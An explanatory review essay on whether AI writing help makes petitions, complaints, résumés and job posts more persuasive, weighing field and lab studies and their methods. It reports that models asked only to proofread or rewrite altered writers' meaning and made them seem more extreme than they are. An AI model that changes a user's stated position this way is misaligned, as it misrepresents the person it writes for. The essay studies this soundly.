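# Does AI writing assistance make human-written text more persuasive?

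## What is compared and how persuasion is measured

AI writing assistance is help from a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, in drafting, rewriting or editing a text that a person then approves and sends as their own. People use it for persuasive texts such as petitions, complaints, job applications, advertisements and appeals for money. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether this help makes such texts more persuasive than what the same person would have written alone. Some of these results only seem to conflict, because the studies compare different kinds of help and measure persuasion in different ways. Some studies also include AI-only text, which a model writes without a person choosing or editing the wording. This text is a useful comparison, but it doesn't count as assistance.

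### Forms of help

A resident writing to ask the council to keep a local library open might use only a spelling and grammar checker, the lightest form of help. The checker marks errors and leaves the rest of the wording unchanged. Such software counts as non-generative assistance because it composes no new text, and every argument and example in the letter remains the resident's.

The resident might instead write a full draft and ask a language model to rewrite or improve it. The reasons and facts still come from the resident, but the model now determines the wording and tone, and often the emphasis. The model contributes more when it drafts from notes. If the resident provides two bullet points, say that pensioners keep warm in the library in winter and that a homework club meets there on Tuesdays, the model has to connect them and add detail to fill the page. If the resident provides only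 an instruction, such as "write a petition against closing the library", the model has to supply the reasons too. It has no information about the homework club, so it uses common arguments for libraries. The resident contributes the cause and decides whether to accept, change or discard the draft.

People often make few or no changes to a model's text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write political paragraphs and then edit a model's version until it reflected their opinion (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*). The writers changed the model's text only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways.

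The same experiment gives a rough measure of how much each form of AI help changes the way a text and its writer come across. Readers who did not know AI was involved rated the paragraphs and their writers on twenty 0–100 scales, such as clarity and confidence. The average gap between ratings of a writer's own text and the AI-assisted version, which Röttger and colleagues call distortion, was 4.8 points when the model was told to "rewrite" a full paragraph and 6.0 when it was told to "improve" one. The gap was larger, and nearly the same, when the model worked from bullet points (10.2) or only from a number showing how far the writer agreed with a proposition (10.5).

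The line between correction and rewriting also depends on the tool, because a language model asked to proofread may lightly rewrite the text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave language models 86 student essays from 2021 and, in one condition, asked only for grammar fixes. The edits still shifted the meaning. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars; the model dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would have to wait until it could introduce them efficiently.

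People seem to use AI more often to work on existing text than to draft new text. According to a Harvard summary of the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, about two-thirds of work-related writing requests involve modifying text, which includes editing, critiquing and summarising. An experiment in which the model drafts from only an instruction therefore tests a real but probably less common use.

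### Three kinds of outcome

The easiest way to measure persuasion is to ask judges how persuasive a text is, which is called rated persuasiveness. This takes a few minutes per judge and doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

Attitude change is the shift in how much a reader agrees with a claim. Researchers measure it by asking readers to rate their agreement, usually on a 0–100 scale, before and after they read the text. Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the argument, so a careful study includes a control group that reads about another subject. In the persuasion test by Röttger and colleagues, the control group read about topics such as coral reefs and lighthouses.

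A behavioural outcome is something readers do, such as signing a petition, donating, inviting an applicant to interview or granting a refund. This is usually what the writer wanted, but it is also the hardest outcome to observe and the most susceptible to influences outside the text.

Readers can find a message well argued without changing their opinion, so *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats ratings as a proxy for attitude change. The evidence for using ratings this way is largely correlational. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude.

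That figure shows that people who rate a message highly also tend to agree with it. Someone choosing between two texts needs to know whether the one with the higher average rating also moves readers further, and it may not. Suppose three readers rate text A 50, 70 and 90 and move 1, 3 and 5 points, while three others rate text B 40, 60 and 80 and move 2, 4 and 6 points. Across the six readers, ratings and movement correlate at about 0.83, yet text A has the higher average rating (70 against 60) and the smaller average effect (3 points against 4). Comparisons of assisted and unassisted writing are comparisons between texts, so a correlation across readers does little to justify using ratings in them.

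Whether changing people's attitudes also changes their behaviour is more disputed. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to people about real petitions. The conversations increased both support for the petitions and the rate of signing, but the versions of the AI that increased support most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions, and 0.18 across 8 persuasion strategies in a second experiment. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation.

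I would not lean too hard on those two correlations.

Eight or fifteen data points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the strategies in the second experiment differed little in their effect on signing, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. O'Keefe (2021), *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, draws on far more studies and points the other way. Across 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. AI's gains in changing attitudes can also extend to behaviour. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI working alone changed attitudes more than human experts did, and it also raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers.

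A gain in attitudes is thus decent evidence that behaviour will follow, but it does not show how much behaviour will change, or whether it will change in a particular setting. Behaviour also depends heavily on things other than the text. People can sign the library petition only if they come across it, which depends on whether the resident shares it, and a job application competes with the others in the pile. Writing can also change behaviour without changing attitudes, as when an official grants a clearly organised complaint because it is easy to process.

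### Augmentation and synergy

"Better" also depends on what the result is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate two standards. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy means that they also do better than the AI alone.

Suppose that text written by a person alone moves readers 4 points, text written by AI alone moves them 7, and text written by the two together moves them 6. The augmentation is 2 points (6 − 4), but there is no synergy because the joint text moves readers 1 point less than the AI-only text (6 − 7). If the AI-only text moved readers only 3 points, the same 6 would count as synergy because it would be higher than both the person's result and the AI's.

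Which standard matters depends on the decision. A job applicant who has to answer for a cover letter in person will mostly care about augmentation. A charity deciding whether its staff should edit AI-written appeals needs to know about synergy, because it could send the appeals unedited. Many experiments can't be used to judge synergy because they have no AI-only group.

### Separating the help from everything else

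People who choose to write with AI differ from people who don't. They may be busier, less confident as writers, or more used to applying for things. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets AI help. Any differences between the two groups before they write are then due to chance, and are likely to be smaller when the groups are larger.

Outside the laboratory, researchers often cannot assign anything and have to make do with the way a company happened to release a tool. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group that received the tool with the change in a group that did not. Imagine two job sites:

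| | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site that adds an AI tool | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Site without the tool | 22% | 25% | +3 points |

Hiring rose by 3 points at the site without the tool and by 6 points at the first site, which had it, so difference-in-differences estimates the tool's effect at 6 − 3 = 3 points. The change at the first site alone would suggest 6 points, and comparing the two sites only afterwards would suggest 1 point.

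Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the release. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still unproven. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study the petition site Change.org, which released its AI tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before releasing it in Australia.

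Researchers usually express the uncertainty in such an estimate as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An estimated gain of 2 points with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5 is reasonable evidence of some benefit. The same estimate with an interval from −3 to 7 is compatible with harm, no effect or a large gain. Researchers would report the second result as "not significant", but it doesn't show that AI assistance has no effect.

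Studies also use different scales, and Hedges' g puts them on a common one. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction because the raw figure runs slightly too high in small samples:

g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (average with help − average without help) / standard deviation

Here N is the total number of people in the two groups, and the standard deviation pools both groups. If text written with AI help moves readers 6 points, text written without it moves them 4, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A g of 0.8 on rated persuasiveness is not equivalent to a g of 0.8 on donations, because the outcomes differ even though the scale is the same.

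### Access and use

The effect of having access to an AI writing tool can differ from the effect of using it, because some people who are offered the tool don't use it. When Abdulhai and colleagues randomly gave 55 writers access to a language model for an essay, 28 used it little or not at all to generate text, and 12 of the 55 refused to generate any of their essay with it. An average over all 55 measures the effect of access, whereas the effect of use concerns only the writers who used the model's help.

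The effect of having access to a tool can be much smaller than the effect of using it. If half the writers use the tool and gain 4 points each, while the other half ignore it and gain nothing, the effect of access is 2 points. Dividing those 2 points by the share of writers who use the tool gives the 4-point effect of use, provided that the offer changes nothing for those who decline it. That condition may fail on a public petition site, because readers who start to suspect AI may become warier of every petition, including those that people wrote unaided. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, because it brings back the self-selection that random assignment removed.

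Corpus and colleagues measured the effect of having access to an AI writing tool. They estimate that the tool generated over half of the petitions that people wrote while they had access to it, so their results also average in many petitions written without its help. That average is the right measure for a platform deciding whether to install a tool, but a writer deciding whether to use one needs to know the effect of using it.

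### Four views

Researchers and commentators hold four broad views, depending on how they weigh these measures. The first is that AI help makes people's writing more persuasive and that readers respond accordingly. The second is that the text improves, but that better text often doesn't bring more signatures, money or job offers. The third is that AI help gives a writer an advantage, but that the advantage fades once everyone has the same help and readers can no longer learn anything about the writer from polished prose. People who hold the fourth view compare the assisted writer with AI alone instead of with an unassisted writer, and they think the assisted writer does worse.

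## The view that AI help makes writing more persuasive

Supporters of this view argue that most people write petitions, complaints and applications only now and then, so they leave out a step in the argument, apologise for asking, or put the request where a busy reader will miss it. A language model can fix these faults in seconds, making the text clearer, fuller and more confident. A reader who understands the request and thinks well of the writer is then more likely to agree.

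The main evidence comes from studies of political opinions, complaints to financial firms and job applications. Only the job-application study randomly assigned people to receive help and tracked real consequences for them, but its software did not write any text.

### How the writer comes across

Röttger and colleagues began with 1,501 British adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. Each writer received three political propositions from a pool of 100, for example that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, they rated their agreement numerically, gave their reasons in at least two bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models that were current in June 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own paragraph from one of those inputs. After making any edits, the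 writers chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, and they chose the AI version 63% of the time.

The 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs and their writers on the twenty 0–100 scales and guessed nine other attributes, such as the writer's education, income and gender. With AI help, writers seemed more competent, more positive, more opinionated and more likely to come from a privileged background.

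Someone who wants to persuade would welcome most of that. But Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers to describe themselves on the same questions, and found that readers' impressions were less accurate when AI had helped.

### Opinions and trust

To test whether these impressions affect what readers think, Röttger and colleagues recruited 7,996 new readers in June 2026. Each read five paragraphs, all on different propositions: two written by people alone, two written with AI assistance and one on an unrelated topic. The researchers measured how far readers' agreement moved towards the side each paragraph took. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on the 100-point scale than those written by people alone.

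The gain depended heavily on distortion, meaning how much AI help had changed readers' impressions. AI-assisted text moved readers 2.87 points further than the writer's own text when distortion was high, but there was no significant difference when it was low.

A separate test with 802 readers measured trust with money. For each paragraph, the reader received 20p and could give any part of it to the writer. Under the stated rules, the writer would receive three times that amount and decide how much to return, so it made sense to give money only to a writer who seemed trustworthy. In reality, the researchers paid back 1.5 times whatever the reader gave. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. The difference was 2.49p where distortion was high and 0.58p where it was low.

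The average persuasion gain of 1.41 points is hard to generalize because the paragraphs were not a typical sample. They came from 1,501 pairs, each with a person's own paragraph and a version a model drafted from that person's bullet points. Röttger and colleagues dropped the pairs in which the writer preferred their own text. From the rest, they took the 200 pairs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least, for a total of 800 paragraphs. The average is therefore roughly the midpoint between the gains in the two groups, which were 2.87 points and about zero.

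That midpoint, about 1.4 points, is a fair estimate for ordinary text if the gain rises steadily with distortion and the typical pair is halfway between the two groups. If the typical pair is only a quarter of the way up, its gain is about 0.7 points. The distortion measure can't fall below zero, and such measures often have a long upper tail, which would put the typical pair nearer the low end. Testing a random sample of pairs would settle the question.

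Dropping the pairs in which writers preferred their own text is easier to defend, since those writers presumably would not have sent the AI version. But the result then applies only to people who like the model's text. The average effect of offering the tool would probably be smaller.

It is also hard to say whether distortion caused the gain, because the level of distortion in each pair was not randomly assigned. Distortion can be high because the model wrote an unusually strong paragraph or because the person wrote an unusually weak one. And since AI made writers seem more extreme, some of the extra movement may have come from text that took a stronger position than its writer held. The resident in the library example might want to keep the building open on shorter hours. A text that persuades readers to oppose any cuts would still count as persuasive on this measure, even though that is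 not the resident's position.

Another difficulty is that the writers edited so lightly that the assisted paragraphs were close to AI-only text, except that the reasons came from a person's bullet points. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found that people who wrote with AI felt in full control because they could always edit the result. That feeling may help explain why so few of them see a need to edit. People with a job or a refund at stake may edit more, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge.

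The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model working from someone's reasons can write a more persuasive paragraph than that person does. It is much weaker evidence about someone who writes a full letter and asks for improvements. Distortion was only about half as large when the model reworked a complete paragraph, and pairs with little distortion showed no gain in persuasion. These results suggest that light editing does little to make a text more persuasive, but they don't establish it, because every AI-assisted paragraph in the persuasion test started from bullet points.

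Evidence about AI persuading on its own doesn't fill that gap. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts covered 16,088 conversations about political issues, but in a conversation the model can ask what the other person thinks and answer their objections, while someone writing a letter has to guess what the objections will be.

### Attempts to reduce the distortion

Supporters might reply that writers can keep the clarity without the exaggeration. Röttger and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, and none worked without a drawback.

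The researchers had already asked writers which changes they would accept. Writers were most comfortable with seeming clearer and more relevant, and least comfortable with seeming more extreme or less open to changing their minds. So in an experiment with 669 new writers, some saw pop-up warnings that AI could have the welcome effects, some that it could have the unwelcome ones, and some that it could have both, while a control group saw no warning. Writers who got a warning had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a paragraph, but they still preferred the AI text.

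In the next experiment, with 769 writers, the researchers changed the model's output instead. For one version, they added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asking the model not to distort the writer's position. This did not significantly reduce the effect.

The other version, called reranking, did reduce the exaggeration, from 7.4 points to 3.4. Röttger and colleagues trained one model to predict how strong an opinion readers would see in an AI paragraph, and a second to predict, from the writer's bullet points, how strong an opinion readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. The writing model then produced two sets of five candidates, and the system picked the one whose predicted strength was closest to that predicted for the writer's own paragraph. It penalised overstatement more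 than understatement because more writers objected to overstatement.

Writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph less often with reranking (48.8% of cases) than without it (58.9%). Reranking also removed part of what they valued. The boost to how confident and how clear they seemed shrank by about 27% each, and the boost to how knowledgeable they seemed shrank by about 17%. Writers who seemed more extreme to readers also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52), and reranking most weakened the qualities that were most closely correlated with extremity.

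Nobody has tested whether the reranked paragraphs also persuade less. The earlier results suggest they might, since AI help persuaded more where it distorted more. If so, making a tool more faithful to the writer would make it less persuasive as well as less popular, and companies would have little commercial reason to do it.

### Complaints to financial firms

Consumer complaints can be used to measure persuasion by what readers do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, passes complaints on to banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies, which have to respond and have the power to grant the consumer's request. The bureau also publishes many of the complaints, together with what the firm did.

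Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers ran the text through a commercial detector. They counted a complaint as likely AI if the detector gave at least a 99% probability of AI help, and as likely human if it gave 5% or less. Almost no complaints reached the 99% threshold before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suggests that the detector rarely mistook human writing for AI. By March 2024, 9.8% of complaints reached it.

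After ChatGPT's release, firms granted relief in 49.3% of the complaints likely written with AI and 39.9% of those likely written without it. Relief means money or another remedy, such as a change to the terms of a loan.

The strict cut-offs make the groups cleaner but leave out the complaints in between, which could well include those that a person wrote and a model polished. The study therefore probably compares complaints worded largely by AI with complaints people wrote alone, and it provides little evidence about lighter help. The detector also can't distinguish someone who gave the model a detailed draft from someone who gave it one line.

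An earlier version of the research, *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2024), found relief rates of 56.3% and 36.5% in 824,525 complaints, a gap of almost 20 points. The later version adds five months of data and defines human writing more loosely, and its gap is less than half as large.

The gap also doesn't show what effect AI had, because people chose whether to use it. Shin and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether people use AI but are otherwise unrelated to whether they get relief. Their instruments were the share of households in the complainant's zip code with Internet access and the share of residents there who speak a language other than English at home. AI use was more common where either share was higher. Using these instruments and adjusting for the date, state, product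 and content of the complaint, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). They also found signs that, without AI, the people who used it would have done worse than those who didn't.

The method works only if the two features are linked to relief only through AI use. Shin and colleagues checked this with 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found no significant link between either feature and relief. This offers limited reassurance because the link they needed to rule out is tiny. On their estimates, moving from a district where no household has Internet access to one where every household does would raise AI use by about 6 percentage points at most. If using AI adds 6.9 points to the chance of relief, the overall relief rate would then rise by less than half a point. Yet at a relief rate of around 40%, the confidence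 interval in their check runs from about 6 points less relief to 3 points more, so the check could have missed a direct link several times larger than the effect of interest.

For the same reason, these instruments alone could hardly produce so narrow an interval. The 6.9-point estimate probably comes mostly from directly comparing AI and human complaints, adjusted for subject, date and place.

Another of their checks gives more cause for doubt. They compared regions where AI complaints eventually appeared with regions where they never did, and found that relief rose more in the AI regions after ChatGPT's release. If their coefficient is on the same scale as the main estimate, the difference was 5.7 points, which is more than AI help could explain. Even if one in five complaints in those regions used AI and each gained 7 points, the average would rise by only 1.4 points. Relief in those regions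 was probably rising for other reasons too.

Shin and colleagues avoid these problems in their experiments by comparing two versions of the same complaint. They had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints to be clearer, more coherent or more professional while keeping the facts. Participants imagined handling complaints for a firm, read five different ones, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Editing raised the rating by 0.31 points among 301 members of the public and by 0.32 among 303 people who had worked in finance.

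The edited complaints in those two experiments were longer than the originals, which might have helped them. A third experiment therefore used 50 new pairs of about equal length, with 406 participants who had also worked in finance. The gain was 0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.31. Matching the lengths may partly explain why this gain was smaller than the earlier ones, but the complaints were also different, and ChatGPT had edited them only for clarity.

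In an earlier pilot study, participants who read old complaints gave an average of 4.75 to those that had won money and 4.20 to those that had not. The effect of editing was between a third and three-fifths as large as this difference, which is a lot for a change of wording. Editing improved the impression that the writing made much more. In another pilot, unedited complaints scored between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 7 for clarity, coherence and professionalism, while edited ones scored between 5.7 and 6.0. Most of that improvement did not carry over into willingness to pay.

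These experiments are the best support for the view that AI makes a finished text more persuasive by polishing it. The persuasion test by Röttger and colleagues left out this kind of help. The main weakness of the experiments is that no one in them was spending a firm's money. Also, the people who wrote the complaints never saw the edits, so they could not reject a sentence that misstated their case.

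### Résumés and hiring

The largest experiment on writing help, reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), took place before ChatGPT. In June and July 2021, an online marketplace for freelance work randomly selected half of 480,948 new jobseekers to get a writing tool as they filled in the profile that serves as their résumé. The main analysis covers the 194,700 who completed a profile that the site approved.

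The tool corrected spelling, grammar and punctuation, and commented on word choice and tone. It underlined a word or phrase and suggested a replacement when the jobseeker hovered over it. It could not write a paragraph or respond to a request, and the profiles stayed the same length, about 70 words on average. The experiment is evidence that better writing helps people, but it did not test generative assistance such as ChatGPT's.

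Within 28 days, employers had hired 3.09% of the jobseekers without the tool and about 3.34% of those with it. This is a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%), or about one more person hired for every 400 who had the tool. The study's lead author told Blumberg, in an interview for MIT's business school, that of two identical workers, "the one with the better-written resume is more likely to get hired".

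Among people who found hourly work, those with the tool earned $19.01 an hour and those without it earned $17.25, a 10% difference that was barely statistically significant. Jobseekers with the tool did not ask for more money, and there was hardly any bargaining. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the tool changed which people got hired, with more jobs going to workers who charged higher rates. The result therefore doesn't mean that a given worker can expect to earn 10% more by correcting a résumé.

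The 8% gain in hiring is surprisingly large for the change in the writing. Résumés written without the tool had 4.4 errors on average, and the tool reduced errors by about 5%, or roughly one error in every five résumés. In earlier data from the same site, each extra error was associated with 1.4% fewer hires, so the drop in errors would explain a rise in hiring of only about 0.3%. Perhaps the tool improved the writing in ways that an error count misses. The published version of the study (2025) also found that the résumés had become easier to read. Or the true gain may be nearer the bottom of the interval. Some of the gain may also have come from jobs that other applicants would otherwise have gotten, because people with and without the tool were competing on the same site.

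Wiles and colleagues use employers' later ratings to study why good writing helps. Employers may take it as a sign of ability or care. If so, a tool that improves everyone's writing would mislead them, and they should be disappointed with some of the people they hire. Alternatively, clear writing may make it easier to see what an applicant can do.

Employers' private ratings averaged 8.63 out of 10 for workers without the tool and 8.56 for workers with it, not a significant difference. Employers were also equally likely to rehire both groups. Wiles and colleagues take this as support for the clarity explanation.

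The ratings are less informative than they seem, because about 100 of every 108 hires in the group with the tool would have happened without it. If employers had rated the eight extra workers one point lower than the rest, the group's average would have dropped by only 0.07, almost exactly the difference in the data. Wiles and colleagues recognise the problem and calculate that the extra workers are unlikely to have been as much as 2.4 points worse, but they could still have been noticeably worse.

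They also built a model to show how clearer writing could raise hiring without disappointing anyone. Suppose that 50 of 100 jobseekers are worth $20 an hour to an employer and 50 are worth $10. An able worker can prove their ability by writing a clear résumé, but this is no easier for them than for anyone else. A less able worker can't prove high ability, however clear the résumé.

If 25 able workers make the effort, employers pay them $20. The remaining 75 people look alike, and because 25 of them are able, employers pay each one the average value of that group:

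(25 × $20 + 50 × $10) / 75 = $13.33

An able worker will therefore write a clear résumé if the effort costs less than $6.67, the difference between the two wages. A writing tool lowers that cost, so more able workers write clearly. If 40 now do, only 10 remain among the other 60 people, whose wage falls to $11.67. Employers still get work worth the wages they pay, so their satisfaction doesn't change. The less able workers earn less because fewer able people remain in their group to raise its average.

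This explanation assumes that no tool lets a weak applicant produce a convincing résumé. That is reasonable for software that corrects spelling, but much less plausible for a language model that can turn one line into a fluent account of someone's experience. Wiles and colleagues themselves expect such tools to destroy whatever value writing has as a sign of ability.

Two of the same researchers, Wiles and Horton, later studied AI writing help for employers on an online labour market. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* reports an experiment that offered a random group of employers an AI-written first draft of their job advertisement. Those employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches between employers and workers did not rise. The advertisements were more generic and less informative, and the additional ones came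 from employers who were less intent on hiring.

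## The view that better text does not bring better results

People who hold the second view accept that AI help improves the text and that judges notice, but they doubt that it gets the writer much better results. People sign a petition if they come across it and care about the cause, and an employer fills a job if a suitable person applies and the employer still wants to hire. Wording matters in both cases, but it may not be the main obstacle. Even in the complaint experiments, where participants had to read every text, ChatGPT's edits improved the writing much more than they raised willingness to pay.

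The evidence comes mainly from a petition site and a job site. In 2023, both introduced tools that write a full draft from a short description, so their data don't cover lighter help such as polishing.

### Petitions on Change.org

Change.org built its tool on an OpenAI model. The site tested it on some users from April to September 2023, then launched it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October. Internal logistics delayed the Australian launch until late December. Corpus and colleagues used 279,131 petitions to compare the eleven weeks between the two launches with the fifteen months before testing began.

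Relative to Australia, the median petition grew by 54 words, or 49%, and petitions became about 9% more similar to one another in content. Their vocabulary became more varied, and verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles. Petitions also became about one and a half school grades harder to read, whereas the software that raised hiring by 8% in the résumé experiment by Wiles and colleagues made writing easier to read.

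Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions, about half written before the tool was introduced and half after. Average persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12 on a five-point scale, a standardised difference of d = 0.86 (Hedges' g without the small-sample correction). Ratings of writing quality rose by a similar amount.

Corpus and colleagues measured results by whether a petition received at least one comment within 30 days and whether it ever reached ten signatures. Both thresholds are low, but before the tool became available, only 35% of petitions met the first and 39% the second. A comment indicates strong support because the site invites people to comment only after they sign.

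Neither the share of petitions with a comment nor the share with ten signatures rose with access to the tool. The first changed by −2.51 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.36 to +1.34) and the second by −5.33 points.

Petitions also did no better at reaching thresholds above ten signatures, or in total signatures and comments. These measures matter because the first ten signatures may come from friends who would sign anything, while wording may matter more to strangers.

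### How much benefit could the study have missed?

The confidence interval for comments includes small gains from access to the tool, and the effect of using it could be larger. If writers used the tool for half of the petitions they wrote with access to it, and access made no difference to the rest, the estimated effect of use is twice that of access, or −5.0 points, with an upper confidence limit of about +2.7.

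The true share of petitions written with the tool is uncertain. Corpus and colleagues trained software to recognise the tool's drafts. In the last of the eleven weeks, it labelled 67.9% of petitions in the three countries with access as AI-written. It also labelled 27.7% in Australia as AI-written, partly by mistake and partly because Australians could use ChatGPT. If the 40-point gap better measures how much the tool added, the upper limit rises to about 3.3 points.

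A gain of 2.7 percentage points on a base of 35% would be a relative improvement of about 8%, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit for people who use the tool.

The result is evidence against a benefit as large as the ratings would suggest. Before the tool was introduced, each additional point of rated persuasiveness was associated with 2.4 times the odds of getting a comment. If better wording had caused that difference, the 0.66-point rise in ratings would have increased the share of petitions with a comment from 35% to about 49%. Even if the tool was responsible for only half of the rise, the share should have reached 42%. The upper end of the interval is 36.3%.

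The likely reason is that wording was never the main cause of a petition's success. Someone who writes a convincing petition unaided may also know the issue well, have supporters ready and be willing to spend an evening messaging them. The tool can supply convincing text to someone with none of these advantages. After the tool's launch, each additional point of rated persuasiveness was associated with only 1.2 times the odds of a comment.

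The ratings call for some caution because the two sets of petitions came from different periods, and anything else that changed in between, including the spread of ChatGPT, could have affected the scores. The detection software labelled 9% of the earlier petitions and 53% of the later ones as AI-written. For AI to explain the whole 0.66-point rise, AI-written petitions would have to score about 1.5 points higher than the others (0.66 / 0.44), which is a lot on a five-point scale. The judges also didn't know the communities, so they may have been easier to impress than the neighbours a petition was meant for.

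### Did the tool do harm?

I think the drop in signatures is weak evidence of harm. The main analysis treats each month as a separate piece of evidence, which makes such a large drop very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001). When Corpus and colleagues treated each country as a separate piece of evidence instead, the interval ran from −11.61 to +0.95, which includes zero. That method is unreliable with only four countries, so the uncertainty is hard to measure. They also found no clear change in either direction when they adjusted for characteristics of the writers and petitions, such as whether the writer was new to the site.

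The result also depends heavily on Australia, which supplied only about 6% of the petitions. Across all four countries, the share with ten signatures fell from 39% to 37%, much less than the estimated drop of 5.33 points. Part of that estimate may therefore come from Australian petitions doing better. Replacing Australia alone with a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India gave similar results, which somewhat eases this concern.

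The share of petitions that named a decision-maker, such as a minister or company, fell from 21% to 11%. If the new drafting process led people to skip naming one, petitions could have lost support because of the process rather than the model's prose.

### Writers who posted more than once

A new tool might attract weaker writers, which would hide any benefit to existing writers. Corpus and colleagues found no sign that the number of people writing petitions changed. They also compared the first and second petitions of 4,611 people who wrote at least two.

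| Access to the tool | Change in length | Change in odds of a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither petition | +6% | −18% |
| Second petition only | +39% | −25% |
| Both petitions | +7% | −34% |

Second petitions did worse than first ones in every group. Corpus and colleagues attribute much of this to regression to the mean, since an unusually good result is partly luck and the next one tends to be more ordinary. The additional decline among people who gained access (25% against 18%) could easily be due to chance. The largest decline was among people who had the tool both times, which gaining access can't explain.

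These figures are associations, because the writers were not randomly assigned to the three groups. People who returned after the launch may have differed from those who returned earlier, and they also posted later. The comparison shows no sign of a benefit, but it doesn't establish harm.

The tool also didn't seem to help writers whose first petition had drawn no comments. Among more than 3,000 of them, those with access to the tool did no better on their second petition than those without it. Earlier research had found that AI often helps the weakest performers most, so this group should have had the most to gain.

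### Text and promotion

Most petitions depend on promotion outside the site, through social media, news coverage or messages to friends. Corpus and colleagues could see how many people signed a petition but not how many read it, so they couldn't measure how persuasive the text was to each reader.

A more persuasive text may not get a petition more signatures if fewer people open it. Suppose 100 people open the library petition and 10% sign, so it gets ten signatures. With a better text, 12% might sign, but if the resident shares the petition less and only 80 people open it, it gets nine or ten signatures and may miss the threshold.

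Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations for their result. The drafts may be polished but lack the personal and local knowledge that a good petition needs, because the model doesn't have it. Readers may suspect AI and trust the petition less, although at the time the site carried no notice that a petition might be AI-written. Or writers may feel less attached to a petition they barely wrote, and so do less to promote it.

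If the weakness was in the prose, a current model might help, because it would probably write a better draft than one from 2023. It would do little for a petition that nobody shares. Change.org has made its AI tool more prominent, and by early 2026 some visitors to its home page could start a petition only by using AI.

### Job posts

*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) uses a randomized experiment, so it does not need to compare countries. In June and July 2023, an online marketplace for freelance work randomly chose some of 181,962 new employers and offered them AI help as they started their first job post. Employers who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, and the model wrote a draft that they could edit. According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most employers who used it left the draft unchanged.

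Employers used the AI for about 75% of the posts in the group that had the offer. For every 1,000 employers, the results were:

| | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who posted a job | 248 | 304 |
| Applications received | 4,051 | 5,233 |
| Employers who hired someone | 48 | 48 |

The estimate of no additional hires is fairly precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly two fewer hires per 1,000 employers to two more, so the offer could have raised hiring by about 4% at most.

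With the offer, 15.7% of posts led to a hire, compared with 19.2% without it. That comparison is misleading on its own, because some of the posts made with the offer would not have existed without it. But it is still possible to work out what happened to employers who would have posted anyway.

Suppose that all 248 of those employers still posted when offered the tool. The other 56 posts then exist only because of the tool. If none of the 56 led to a hire, the original 248 employers made all 48 hires, the same number as without AI. If the 56 led to hires at the usual rate, they account for about 11 of the 48, which leaves 37 for the original employers, over a fifth fewer than without AI. However the hires are divided, the employers who would have posted anyway didn't gain, apart from the small margin of error in the total.

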